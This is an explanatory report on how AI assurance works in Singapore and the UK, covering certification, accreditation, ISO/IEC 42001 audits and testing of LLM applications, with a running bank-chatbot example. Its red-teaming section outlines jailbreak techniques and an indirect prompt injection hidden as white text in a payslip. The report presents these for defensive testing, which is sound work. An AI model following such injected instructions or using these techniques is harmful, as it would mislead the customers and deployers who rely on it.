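# Third-party AI assurance: how sandboxes and accredited assessors work in Singapore and the UK

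## What is third-party AI assurance, and who checks the assessors?

Third-party AI assurance is the testing, auditing or certification of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of the organisation behind it, by an assessor that neither supplied the system nor uses it. The broader term, AI assurance, means measuring, evaluating and communicating how far people can trust an AI system, whoever does the work. This broader definition follows the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Most of the other vocabulary is older than AI and comes from conformity assessment, the practice of checking whether products, processes, people and organisations meet stated requirements.

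A recurring example will be a bank whose chatbot answers customers' questions about loans, such as what the monthly payments would be or what happens after a missed one. The bank's staff built the chatbot using another company's foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model. They wrote the chatbot's instructions and connected it to the bank's loan documents. The bank did not train the model and knows little about how the other company trained it. The chatbot might quote last year's interest rate, or tell a customer that the bank will lend when it will not.

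### Supplier, customer and third party

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, classifies checks by who carries them out. The first party is the manufacturer or supplier, the second party is the user or purchaser, and the third party is an independent body. An organisation's label depends on what is being checked, so it can hold more than one at once. The bank carries out a second-party check when it tests the foundation model before signing a contract for it, and a first-party check when the same staff test its own finished chatbot. A testing firm with no stake in either company would be a third party to both the model and the chatbot, but it would not be a third party to the chatbot if it had helped to design it.

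First-party checks have advantages because the supplier knows the system best, has full access to it and can test it every day. A customer has less access but a stronger motive to find faults, since it will have to live with them. A third party adds distance from the sale. ISO (2020) added two terms for this distance to ISO's official vocabulary. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality is objectivity about the result. An assessor can be independent without being impartial, for instance if it hopes for repeat business.

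Independence limits what assessors can see, because they rely on the supplier to show them the system. The UK government has acknowledged that assessors often struggle to get the information they need. Firms worry about revealing commercial secrets, and some have not kept records in a form they could hand over. Access can range from a system's inner workings to only documents about it. In the example, the bank can give a tester access to its chatbot and loan documents, but not to the inner workings of a foundation model it does not own.

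Much of the AI assurance industry is not strictly third-party. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK. Only 84 specialised in assurance, while 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms and 33 were adopters working in-house. A developer can be a third party to somebody else's system, but the total is a poor guide to how much independent checking takes place.

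### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object. ISO's introductory page *Conformity assessment* gives the example of a blood test. For the chatbot, a tester might send 500 questions about early repayment and count how many answers agree with the bank's terms. If 480 do, the measurement is 96%, and somebody has to set a requirement to determine whether that is good enough.

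Inspection means regularly checking a product against requirements. An inspector might check every quarter whether the live chatbot still tells customers they are talking to a machine.

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against set criteria. The evidence may include records, interviews and test results. Auditors often examine a management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation controls its work. An auditor at the bank would ask who approves changes to the chatbot, then look for proof that those people approved the last few. For AI, the UK government's roadmap also applies the word to technical audits, in which the auditor tests a model's performance, so a firm that has "audited" a chatbot may or may not have tested the chatbot itself.

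Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process, person or management system meets stated requirements. ISO writes many of those requirements but does not certify anyone, which is left to separate certification bodies. A firm that advertises itself as "ISO certified" therefore holds a certificate from another organisation, and its value depends partly on which one. The best-known such standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's AI management system.

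Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent to carry out specified assessments. People often confuse it with certification, which applies to the product or organisation being assessed, such as a chatbot or a bank. In 2024, for example, DSIT described "AI accreditation services" as a possible new product in the market, then discussed certification schemes in the same sentence.

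Business leaders know some of these activities much better than others. In a survey of 1,347 leaders across seven industries, which DSIT published in the same report, 94% were familiar with performance testing and the same share with compliance audits. Fewer were familiar with conformity assessment (61%) and red teaming (35%), in which testers try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

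### Why anyone buys assurance

A firm that buys an AI system usually cannot tell how good it is. The vendor knows more because it built the system and saw its failures during development, but it also gains by describing the system favourably. Economists call this gap in knowledge asymmetric information. In 1970, George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show that it can ruin a market even for honest sellers.

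Suppose, for illustration, that half the systems for sale are sound and worth £100,000 each to a bank, while the other half are faulty and worth £20,000. A bank that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, £60,000. If a sound system costs £70,000 to build, its vendor loses money at that price and stops selling. Only faulty systems then remain, and once banks realise this, they will pay no more than £20,000.

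With an assessor who passes every sound system and fails every faulty one, a vendor with a pass can charge up to £100,000, which leaves £30,000 to cover the assessor's fee and a profit. The vendor of a sound system has as much reason to want the assessment as the bank has. The scheme works only because the vendor of a faulty system cannot get a pass.

Actual buyers seem to have narrower motives. DSIT's economic analysis suggested that most users of AI assurance want it to protect their reputation, and may not appreciate its other benefits. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants looked for shortcuts when judging whether to trust a technology, such as a familiar brand, word of mouth, or a certificate or kitemark (the British quality mark on goods like motorcycle helmets). They wanted more detail only for high-risk uses. The sample is small, but the finding is believable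 and a little uncomfortable, because it implies that a mark can reassure people who will never learn what the assessor did to award it.

Finance offers better evidence of the information gap itself. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, have now surveyed the industry's use of AI four times. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded to the latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. In the survey, "third-party AI" means AI that a firm gets from an outside supplier, although in assurance that supplier is called the first party.

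The firms knew far less about the AI systems they bought than about those they built. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their internally developed AI, while 24% claimed it for AI from outside. For the outside systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. These systems made up 39% of all the AI systems firms reported and 53% of those they rated as highly material to their business, up from 35% in 2024.

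The 81% may include firms whose vendors supplied certificates or test reports from independent assessors, so it does not show that four firms in five simply take the vendor's word. A contract can also give the vendor a reason to be truthful, if it has to pay when the system falls short. The respondents were also describing their own knowledge, and the regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons between years. Still, the firms did not sound content with the arrangement. Limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting outside AI for 34% of them, and 54% reported difficulty applying their usual methods of managing model risk to vendors' models.

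The Treasury has designated four large technology suppliers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical to the financial system, but as Wraight noted, the resulting oversight covers only their resilience. Regulated firms remain responsible for their own due diligence. In the running example, the bank must therefore find out whether the foundation model is fit to talk to borrowers, although the company selling the model knows the most about it.

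### Who checks the assessors

The argument above depended on an assessor who makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the assessor passes every sound system and also a third of the faulty ones. Three in four of the systems that pass are now sound, and a bank will pay at most £80,000 for one. If the assessor passes everything, the price falls back to £60,000 and the vendors have paid their fees for nothing. The bank cannot tell which sort of assessor it is dealing with, so it has the same problem judging assessors that it had judging systems.

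In 2025, the UK government acknowledged that the quality of goods and services in the country's AI assurance market was unclear. Some organisations certified competence in AI assurance, but none of them was accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

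Accreditation is the established way to check assessors. An accreditation body examines the assessor and confirms that the assessor can do particular kinds of assessment competently, impartially and consistently. It does not examine the AI system. If the bank hires an accredited laboratory, it has grounds to believe the laboratory's figure of 96%, but the accreditation does not affect whether that figure is high or low.

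The chain runs upwards from there. At the bottom is the chatbot. Above it is the assessor, which may be a laboratory or a certification body, and above the assessor is a national accreditation body: UKAS in the UK and the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) in Singapore. ISO publishes standards for these organisations jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, hence the prefix ISO/IEC. Four of them matter most here:

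- ISO/IEC 17011 governs accreditation bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17025 governs laboratories that test or calibrate.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that audit and certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services.

None of the four is specific to AI. Their requirements, such as competent staff, sound methods and protection against conflicts of interest, apply equally to a laboratory that tests concrete. They don't define a sound method for testing a loan chatbot, so that definition has to come from elsewhere.

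An accreditation body could be lax too, so accreditation bodies evaluate one another through an international system of peer review. Those that pass recognise each other's accreditations as equivalent. Until recently, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran these arrangements for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran them for certification bodies. The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both when it began full operations on 1 January 2026, as SAC announced on becoming a full member. Its single recognition agreement will cover what the previous two covered, according to IAF (2026). Under the principle UKAS calls "accredited once, accepted everywhere", a result from an accredited assessor in one country should not need repeating in another.

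The chain of checks ends with these national bodies, which vouch for each other. That is a reasonable place to stop if their reviews are strict and the assessors below them have good standards to work to. For AI, the second condition is doubtful because the technical standards are still developing, as the UK government admitted. It is therefore unclear what standards AI systems or their assessors should meet.

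Methods therefore have to come partly from practice, and governments have set up programmes in which firms can try out AI products under observation. Two kinds of programme are called sandboxes.

An assurance sandbox is a programme in which deployers (organisations that use AI systems) and testers test real applications together and publish what they learn about testing. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the country's infocomm and media regulator, started its first such programme, a pilot, in February 2025.

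A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator supervises the trial of a product, sometimes with guidance or a temporary change of rules. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) takes examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox and a related scheme called AI Live Testing.

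## What does an assurance certificate or report attest?

The bank in the running example could show a customer or a regulator several documents about its chatbot. One might cover how the bank manages all its AI work, and others might cover the chatbot's answers, the method a testing firm used to check them, or the qualifications of the person who ran the tests. The same certifier's logo could appear on all of them, but a pass on one is weak evidence about the rest.

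The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body and also sells several of these types of assessment. In AI Magazine (2024), a BSI staff member described the work as layers, with the management system on the outside, the design of a particular product further in, and how the system actually functions at the centre.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

An organisation of any size that provides or uses AI can apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to BSI's *Building trust in AI* (2025). The bank and the company that built its foundation model could each earn one, but the certificates would cover different work.

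The requirements begin at clause 4, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What are the ISO 42001 requirements*. BSI's *AI governance and assurance webinar* (2026) arranges them as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. In the planning stage, the bank defines the scope of its management system, adopts an AI policy and gives named people responsibility for it. It must then carry out two assessments that are easy to confuse. The AI risk assessment covers anything that could stop the bank from meeting its objectives for AI, such as a fine or a large number of complaints. The AI system impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society, such as a borrower taking out a loan based on last year's interest rate.

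An auditor will want to see the bank's written method for assessing AI risk and proof that somebody has used it, because clause 6 of the standard covers planning the assessment and clause 8 covers carrying it out. NIST, the US standards agency, lists AI risk assessment under both clauses (6.1.2 and 8.2) in a comparison of the standard's final draft with its own risk framework. The bank must repeat its assessments at planned intervals and whenever something significant changes. It must also audit itself, report the results to senior management, and correct both the faults it finds and their causes.

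An annex adds 38 controls in nine groups, according to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A controls list*. They cover areas such as data, suppliers and what the organisation tells users. The bank need not adopt all of them, but it records which ones it applies, and why it left out the others, in a Statement of Applicability. A bank that trains no models could reasonably exclude some controls on training data, but it would struggle to justify excluding the ones on suppliers. In SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, the compliance software company's product chief reports regularly seeing firms mark half the annex "not applicable" with no evidence.

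One of the controls requires an organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and what criteria it will use. The standard does not set a pass mark, so two banks can both conform even if one requires 99% of answers to be correct and the other only 90%, provided that each has reasons for its figure and applies it.

### How the audit runs

Certifiers follow the general rules for management system audits in ISO/IEC 17021-1, with additions for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. The initial audit has two stages.

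In stage 1, the auditors mostly read the scope, the policy, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the results of the bank's internal audit to judge whether the bank is ready for stage 2. If the bank has never audited itself, for example, they will probably delay stage 2 until it has.

In Stage 2, the auditors check whether the bank does what its documents describe. They interview staff, observe work and sample records. For example, they might pick five of the past year's changes to the chatbot and check which tests the bank ran before approving each one and what it did about any failed tests. They don't have time to check every change, so even if the bank followed its procedure for those five, it may have skipped it for others.

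The auditors record each departure from the standard as a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify that the bank has corrected it before granting a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the bank's plan for correcting it, so the bank can receive its certificate with known minor nonconformities still uncorrected. DEKRA, a German certification company, says in its general account of the process that auditors typically verify such a plan at the next audit. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on whether to grant the certificate.

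The certificate lasts three years. The certifier conducts a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits are lighter than the initial audit. At DEKRA, each surveillance audit checks some aspects of the management system, and the first two together cover all of them. Auditors who check supplier controls in the first year may therefore skip them in the second.

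BSI also sells an informal assessment before the formal one, to point out gaps. But ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from giving company-specific advice as consultants. The rule appears in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, uses to review their documents. BSI could tell the bank that nobody has approved its risk assessment, but it could not write the assessment and then certify it.

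The market is still small. BSI was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and by July 2026 BSI had announced its 50th certificate.

### Why a certified company may still ship an unsafe system

Suppose the bank's staff ask the chatbot 500 questions and find 20 wrong answers. A manager reviews them and decides to launch anyway, because a human adviser confirms the terms before any customer signs. She records her reasons, sets a date for another test and tells the complaints team what to expect. An auditor who samples this decision will find a defined criterion, a responsible person and a complete record, and may well conclude that the bank conforms, even though the chatbot still gets 4% of the questions wrong and the auditor may never have tested it.

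ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves it to the organisation to judge whether the manager's decision is sensible, since the organisation chooses how much risk to accept. Auditors can object if the bank ignored an obvious danger or broke its own rules, but they have no external limit for how many wrong answers about loans are acceptable.

A certificate may also cover only part of an organisation. A bank might seek certification only for its fraud detection department, while its chatbot team works in another department. If the bank advertised that it was certified, both the advertisement and the certificate could be truthful, but the advertisement would mislead most readers.

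If the supplier replaces the foundation model a month after the auditors leave, the bank's procedures should trigger new tests, but eleven months could pass before an outsider checks that they did. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) describes internal audits and management reviews under ISO/IEC 42001 as also directed at the performance of the management system, which is related to the chatbot's performance but different from it.

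The certificate still has some value. A bank without such a system may have an accurate chatbot today but no way to notice when it goes wrong. The certificate is evidence that someone is responsible for noticing, and that an outsider has seen them at work. It should make an unsafe release less likely, but an audit of a single company can't show by how much.

### Testing a product against its maker's claims

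A customer who wants to know how well an AI system works needs a test of it. The UK government used an early British example, BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, to illustrate what assurance firms can offer. BSI's staff examine a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended. BSI now markets what appears to be the same service under the name AI Performance.

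According to BSI's *AI Performance*, the assessment verifies that a system meets its manufacturer's claims about performance, bias and robustness, using metrics from international standards. A system with a 9% error rate would therefore meet a claim of 10%, while a much more accurate system with a 2% error rate would fail to meet a claim of 1%. BSI's *AI Algorithm Auditing & Dataset Testing* explains that a successful client receives a letter in which BSI confirms the claimed metrics, so readers need to know the claims to interpret the letter.

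BSI's *About AI Performance* lists the standards behind the tests. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers measuring how well a model sorts items into classes, ISO/IEC TR 24027 covers bias, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 19795-1 covers biometric tests. TR stands for "technical report", an ISO document that gives information but contains no requirements, so a tester can use its methods but a product cannot strictly comply with it. The service handles models that classify, detect objects, divide images into regions or recognise people, which excludes chatbots that generate text.

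Corsight AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, was the first biometrics developer to complete the evaluation. Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI's AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation*, drawing on the company's announcement, says the result confirms that the software complies with standards against bias. This overstates the result because, as noted above, the document on bias is a technical report. The article's list of standards also includes one on segmenting medical images for 3D printing, which has no obvious relevance to facial recognition.

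BSI's review included tests on controlled datasets, fairness checks and trials with degraded data, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*. But the earlier article gives no error rates and does not state what Corsight had claimed. A police force that read only that article would know that BSI had confirmed Corsight's claims, but not how often the software misidentifies people.

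Corsight also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which the later article calls an "accreditation". If Corsight released a redesigned product, this management system certificate would still cover the company's procedures for developing it, assuming the scope included them, but BSI's test results would describe the old product.

### The BSI schemes of October 2026, and TÜV SÜD's

In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The schemes differ in what BSI examines, and even more in how firm the criteria are.

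For biometrics, the criteria come from the European Union's AI Act. The scheme covers systems that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive attributes or infer their emotions. According to BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, BSI evaluates the maker's technical documentation, quality management system and supporting evidence, and a pass supports the CE mark that such a product needs for sale in the EU. Because the assessment also examines how the maker works, it is broader than a performance test, but BSI may not have measured the system's error rates itself. BSI obtained temporary accreditation for this work from the Dutch accreditation body in March (BSI, 2026). A pass means that the evidence satisfied the Act's requirements for that system, but it does not establish whether a police force should use the system on a particular street.

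The language model scheme comes closest to what the bank needs. BSI tests the outputs of a model that a client has adapted and put to use, checking qualities such as accuracy, relevance, safety and reliability. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* promises "defined, measurable criteria" but names no standard for them. The criteria would be the most important part of the report for the bank, because a 96% score on questions that its own staff suggested is weaker evidence than the same score on questions from real customers who had missed payments.

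In its description of the language model service, BSI also advertises that three bodies have accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. Those accreditations are for auditing management systems, so they are relevant to BSI's general standing but are not evidence that anyone has accredited it to test language models.

BSI's product risk management assessment examines how well a client identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product, model or system. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* gives the criteria as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, both of which are guidance. The assessment is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers a single product, and it is less direct than a test. If the bank bought it, BSI could find that the bank had foreseen that its chatbot might quote wrong interest rates and had a reasonable control against this, without counting how often it happens.

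No settled international template exists for certifying AI systems themselves. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are writing guidance for people who design such schemes, ISO/IEC 42007. It was still a draft in autumn 2026, with comments open until 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026). Until there is a template, two certifiers could assess a chatbot in quite different ways.

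TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, launched AI Essentials in November 2026. *TÜV SÜD launches AI Essentials programme for responsible AI use assurance* (Hackett, 2026) describes it as an assurance programme to help organisations establish responsible, secure and trustworthy use of AI. On that description, it covers how an organisation uses AI, so it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a test of any one system.

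### Certifying the method or the person

An assessor can also seek a certificate for its own method. The UK government gives the example of a firm that tests models as part of its audits and obtains a certificate for performance testing. The certifier would compare the firm's procedure with a standard, perhaps checking how it selects test questions, scores answers and keeps records. Two firms with the same certificate should therefore work in similar ways. The certificate does not show that the firm followed the procedure when it tested the bank's chatbot, and it does not cover the firm's findings.

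Few such certificates exist for AI. The government thought the market too immature for them, partly because a certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist. It also noted that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average. The bank's supplier might replace the foundation model more than once in that time, and the testing firm would want to change its methods to suit the new model.

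Certificates of personal competence resemble the qualifications that accountants and dentists hold. An examiner checks an individual's knowledge, and a professional register may also check experience and bind members to professional standards. A pass means that the person had the required skills when assessed, but not that they had enough time or access on a given job, or that they understood lending. A qualified tester can still write a poor report about the bank's chatbot, though the bank has better grounds for hiring that person than for hiring someone unqualified.

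### What TÜV Rheinland had checked at PIP

The best-known dispute about the limits of a certificate concerns silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). EU law required an outside assessor, known as a notified body, to check such products before they could carry the CE mark. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV SÜD.

PIP's documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel. For years the company filled most of its implants with its own cheaper, unapproved gel made from industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, about 300,000 or more women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

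TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality management system and the design documents for the implants. Its auditors visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the unapproved gel. During those years, the auditors did not test finished implants or inspect PIP's business records. Comparing purchases with output would have shown that PIP was selling far more implants than it could have filled with the approved gel it bought.

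In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case brought by the German patient Elisabeth Schmitt, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law decides whether a patient can claim damages when one fails in its duties. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because there was no indication that TÜV Rheinland had received such evidence. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the German court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

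French courts disagreed for years. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Courts in two countries reviewed largely the same audits under the same EU directive and reached different results.

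The PIP case involved more than people misreading a certificate, because PIP deceived its auditors, but the scope of the checks also mattered. Reading the design documents more carefully would not have exposed the fraud, because they described a proper implant. Somebody had to compare them with the product or the invoices. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices later addressed this by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples.

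An auditor of an AI management system is in a similar position to TÜV Rheinland before that change. The bank knows when the auditors are coming, and they work mainly from its records. Certifiers may audit at short notice, for instance to investigate a complaint, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not make surprise visits routine.

### How to read a certificate

Eight details cover most of what matters in a certificate or report: the object assessed, its version, the uses considered, the risks considered, the criteria applied, the date of the assessment, the assessor's identity, and what the assessment left out. The omissions are the hardest to find, because assessors have more reason to list what they did than what they didn't do.

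The table applies the questions to two invented documents that the bank might hold.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Test report on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Management system of the retail lending division | The loan chatbot, including its instructions and loan documents |
| Version | None, since the bank may change its AI systems while the certificate runs | Release 3.2, with the foundation model in use on 1 September |
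| Uses | Developing and running AI for retail lending | Questions in English about early repayment of personal loans |
| Risks | Those the bank identified, with the controls it chose | Answers that contradict the bank's terms |
| Criteria | The standard's requirements and the bank's Statement of Applicability | At least 95% of 500 answers agree with the terms |
| Date | Valid for three years, with yearly visits | Five days of tests in September |
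| Assessor | A certification body with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | A testing firm with no accreditation for this kind of test |
| Left out | The accuracy of any particular answer | Missed payments, mortgages, other languages, attempts to trick the chatbot |

The chatbot scored 96%, so the bank has passed both the test and the certification. If a customer asks what will happen if she misses a payment, neither pass is direct evidence that the reply will be right, because the tester never asked about missed payments and the certifier did not check answers. If she asks about early repayment instead, the test report is relevant, but only while release 3.2 is running on the same foundation model.

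If the supplier replaces that model in October, the test report will describe a chatbot that customers can no longer use. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will still be valid, and it gives some reason to expect that the bank ran its own tests after the change. A regulator who wants confirmation should ask the bank for the October results.

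## How is an AI application tested, and how much do the results prove?

The invented test report on the bank's chatbot covered only English questions about early repayment. Somebody chose that scope, wrote the 500 questions and decided what counted as a wrong answer, and each choice affected the 96% result. One of the most detailed public guides to making such choices is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of foundation model that generates text. The kit is voluntary and deals mainly with testing before launch.

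Testers examine the application, such as a chatbot, more than the model underneath. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons why testing the model is not enough, context and complexity. In context, a model that explains interest rates well may have no information about a particular bank's terms. The application is also more complex than the model, because the bank has added filters, instructions and a search over its loan documents, and any of these can go wrong.

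### Choosing the risks

The final version of the kit covers five risks. The table lists the tests IMDA recommends for each, first on the application's outputs and then on its parts. The system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions to the model.

| Risk | Output tests | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions within the application's subject, and questions outside it that it should decline | The document search, and the answers built on what it finds |
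| Bias in decision making | Comparing results between groups (parity testing); changing a detail that should not matter (perturbation testing) | Model, system prompt, input filters |
| Undesirable content | Which kinds appear and how often; how easily users can elicit them; whether the application also refuses legitimate requests | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | Which kinds of data leak and how often; how easily users can elicit them; whether the application also refuses legitimate requests | Input and output filters, system prompt |
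| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attacks typed by a user (direct), and attacks hidden in material the application reads (indirect) | Input and output filters, system prompt |

Routine use, as well as attacks, can cause an AI application to produce wrong, biased or harmful content, according to *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI).

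Few deployers have the resources to test everything thoroughly. IMDA suggests listing the common uses of the application, checking which of the five risks apply to each, and concentrating on those that could do material harm. Harm tends to be more severe when the public or vulnerable people use the application. It is more likely when nobody reviews the outputs, when users can type whatever they like, or when the deployer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further), which can weaken its built-in safeguards.

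For the bank, accuracy matters most, because a wrong answer about missed payments could cost a customer money. Leakage matters a great deal if the chatbot can look up accounts, but much less if it reads only published terms. Although the chatbot doesn't approve applications, it is making recommendations if it encourages some customers to apply and discourages others, and the bank should test those recommendations for bias. An outside tester can help at this stage, before running any tests, because the bank will overlook some risks when it draws up its own list.

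### Defining a failure and a pass mark

To count hallucinations, a tester needs a rule for recognising them. If the bank has an approved answer to each question, the tester can compare the chatbot's answer with it. Exact matching works for yes-or-no answers. For longer answers, IMDA recommends splitting the text into separate claims. Suppose the approved answer on early repayment contains five facts, and the chatbot makes four claims, three of which are correct. Its precision is 75% (three of its four claims are correct), and its completeness is 60% (it gives three of the five facts).

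The kit suggests that a question-answering application might put precision first, because users can always ask a follow-up question. That argument is weak when the application answers questions about loans, because a customer who has never heard of the early repayment fee will not know to ask about it.

When no approved answer exists, the tester can measure grounding, meaning whether the source documents support each claim. Grounding is easier to check than accuracy but proves less, because an answer that correctly repeats last year's rate sheet is fully grounded but wrong if the rates have since changed.

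Bias needs different measures. Parity testing compares groups, for example by checking whether the application recommends equal shares of creditworthy women and creditworthy men. This requires a reliable record of who was creditworthy. Perturbation testing doesn't need that record. The tester changes "female" to "male" in an otherwise identical case and counts how often the recommendation changes. The tester also has to vary indirect clues, such as "completed National Service", which in Singapore suggests a male citizen. The kit also warns that no system can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose between them, and a tester has no special authority to make that choice.

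When testing for harmful content and leaks, testers count both bad responses and refusals of reasonable requests, because a chatbot could avoid every bad response by refusing everything. For example, a customer who asks how to kill off a loan early should get an answer, even if a filter bans the word "kill".

The deployer then needs a pass mark. IMDA sets no universal one and advises deployers to choose theirs before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the score. The mark can be absolute, such as zero failures on a benchmark of known requests for terrorist material, or comparative, such as performing at least as well as the staff the chatbot replaces or its previous version. Litmus, a testing service that Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) built for other government agencies, by default requires 95% of responses to be safe. A chatbot tested on all 1,600 Litmus prompts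 could therefore give 80 unsafe responses and pass, though a single failure in a high-stakes category still calls for investigation.

Deployers may revise the pass mark after seeing the results if they document their evidence. This can be legitimate, for instance if a human adviser catches the errors later. But a reader who sees only "pass" can't tell that the mark changed, so a report should give both the original and revised marks.

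### Writing the questions

Test questions should resemble the ones real users will ask. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but acknowledges that no single number is right for every test. The set should include questions from both confused and confident customers, questions with spelling mistakes, and rare questions where an error would have serious consequences. In one case the kit describes, the testing firm Resaro checked a system that summarises money-laundering alerts with 400 samples, 100 of which contained realistic errors such as missing values. Such samples matter because an application may answer a question correctly but fail when the same question contains a typing error.

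The bank will also want to know what the chatbot does when the answer isn't in its source material. GovTech's free tool KnowOrNot removes information from that material one piece at a time and checks whether the model still tries to answer. The tester could delete the page on payment holidays, ask the chatbot about them, and see whether it replies that it has no answer.

Writing hundreds of questions by hand is slow, so testers often have a model generate variations. In one test from Singapore's pilot, 68 questions from a company that deploys customer service chatbots became 680 adversarial prompts. The variations cover more wordings but few new subjects, which limits how much a good score proves.

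Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, save more effort. But in January 2026, most of the benchmarks IMDA had planned for Singapore's facts, laws and sensitivities were still in development, and no public benchmark covers this bank's loan terms.

AI Verify Foundation distributes tests through Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run them. The user connects the application, selects a set of tests, connects a model grader if the tests need one, chooses the number of prompts and starts the run. Moonshot then produces a report with a grade from A to E. A reader needs the underlying score and the prompts as well as the grade. The grade may not cover all five risks, because the foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the guide to these test sets, lists only four and leaves out bias in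 decision making. The final kit recommends no public benchmark for bias, on the grounds that each use has its own definition of fairness.

### Benchmarks and red teaming

In a benchmark test, every version of the chatbot gets the same prompts, so the tester can calculate a failure rate and compare versions. A red team adapts to what the chatbot does. If a direct request fails, the team tries another approach, perhaps across ten messages, which a fixed list of prompts cannot easily imitate. IMDA uses "red teaming" broadly, to include harmless simulated customers as well as attackers.

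An attack combines a goal, such as learning another customer's balance, with a technique. A tester might pretend to be a branch manager in a hurry, hide the request in code, split it between two messages, or ask in a language that the filters handle badly. In automated red teaming, another model writes an attack, scores the reply and tries again.

Indirect attacks need more preparation. The tester hides an instruction in something the application will read, then asks an innocent question. If the chatbot accepts uploaded payslips, the tester could add white text on a white background to one of them, instructing the model to say that the loan is approved. The chatbot passes if it treats the text as part of the document and does not follow the instruction.

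Red teamers often report the share of their attacks that succeeded. This share doesn't measure how often an application fails ordinary customers, because the testers were deliberately trying to make it fail. If 30 out of 100 attacks on a bank's application succeed, the bank has a weakness to fix, but that doesn't mean 30% of its customers are getting bad answers. If none succeed, the application may still have weaknesses that the red team wasn't good enough to find.

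### Grading the answers

A simple program can check whether an answer contains the right interest rate, but a person or a model grader has to judge whether a paragraph misleads a borrower. Model graders are fast, but even a fairly good one can badly distort the result. IMDA warns that they can be inconsistent between runs, score longer answers higher and share the weaknesses of the system under test. It recommends that human experts check a sample of their decisions.

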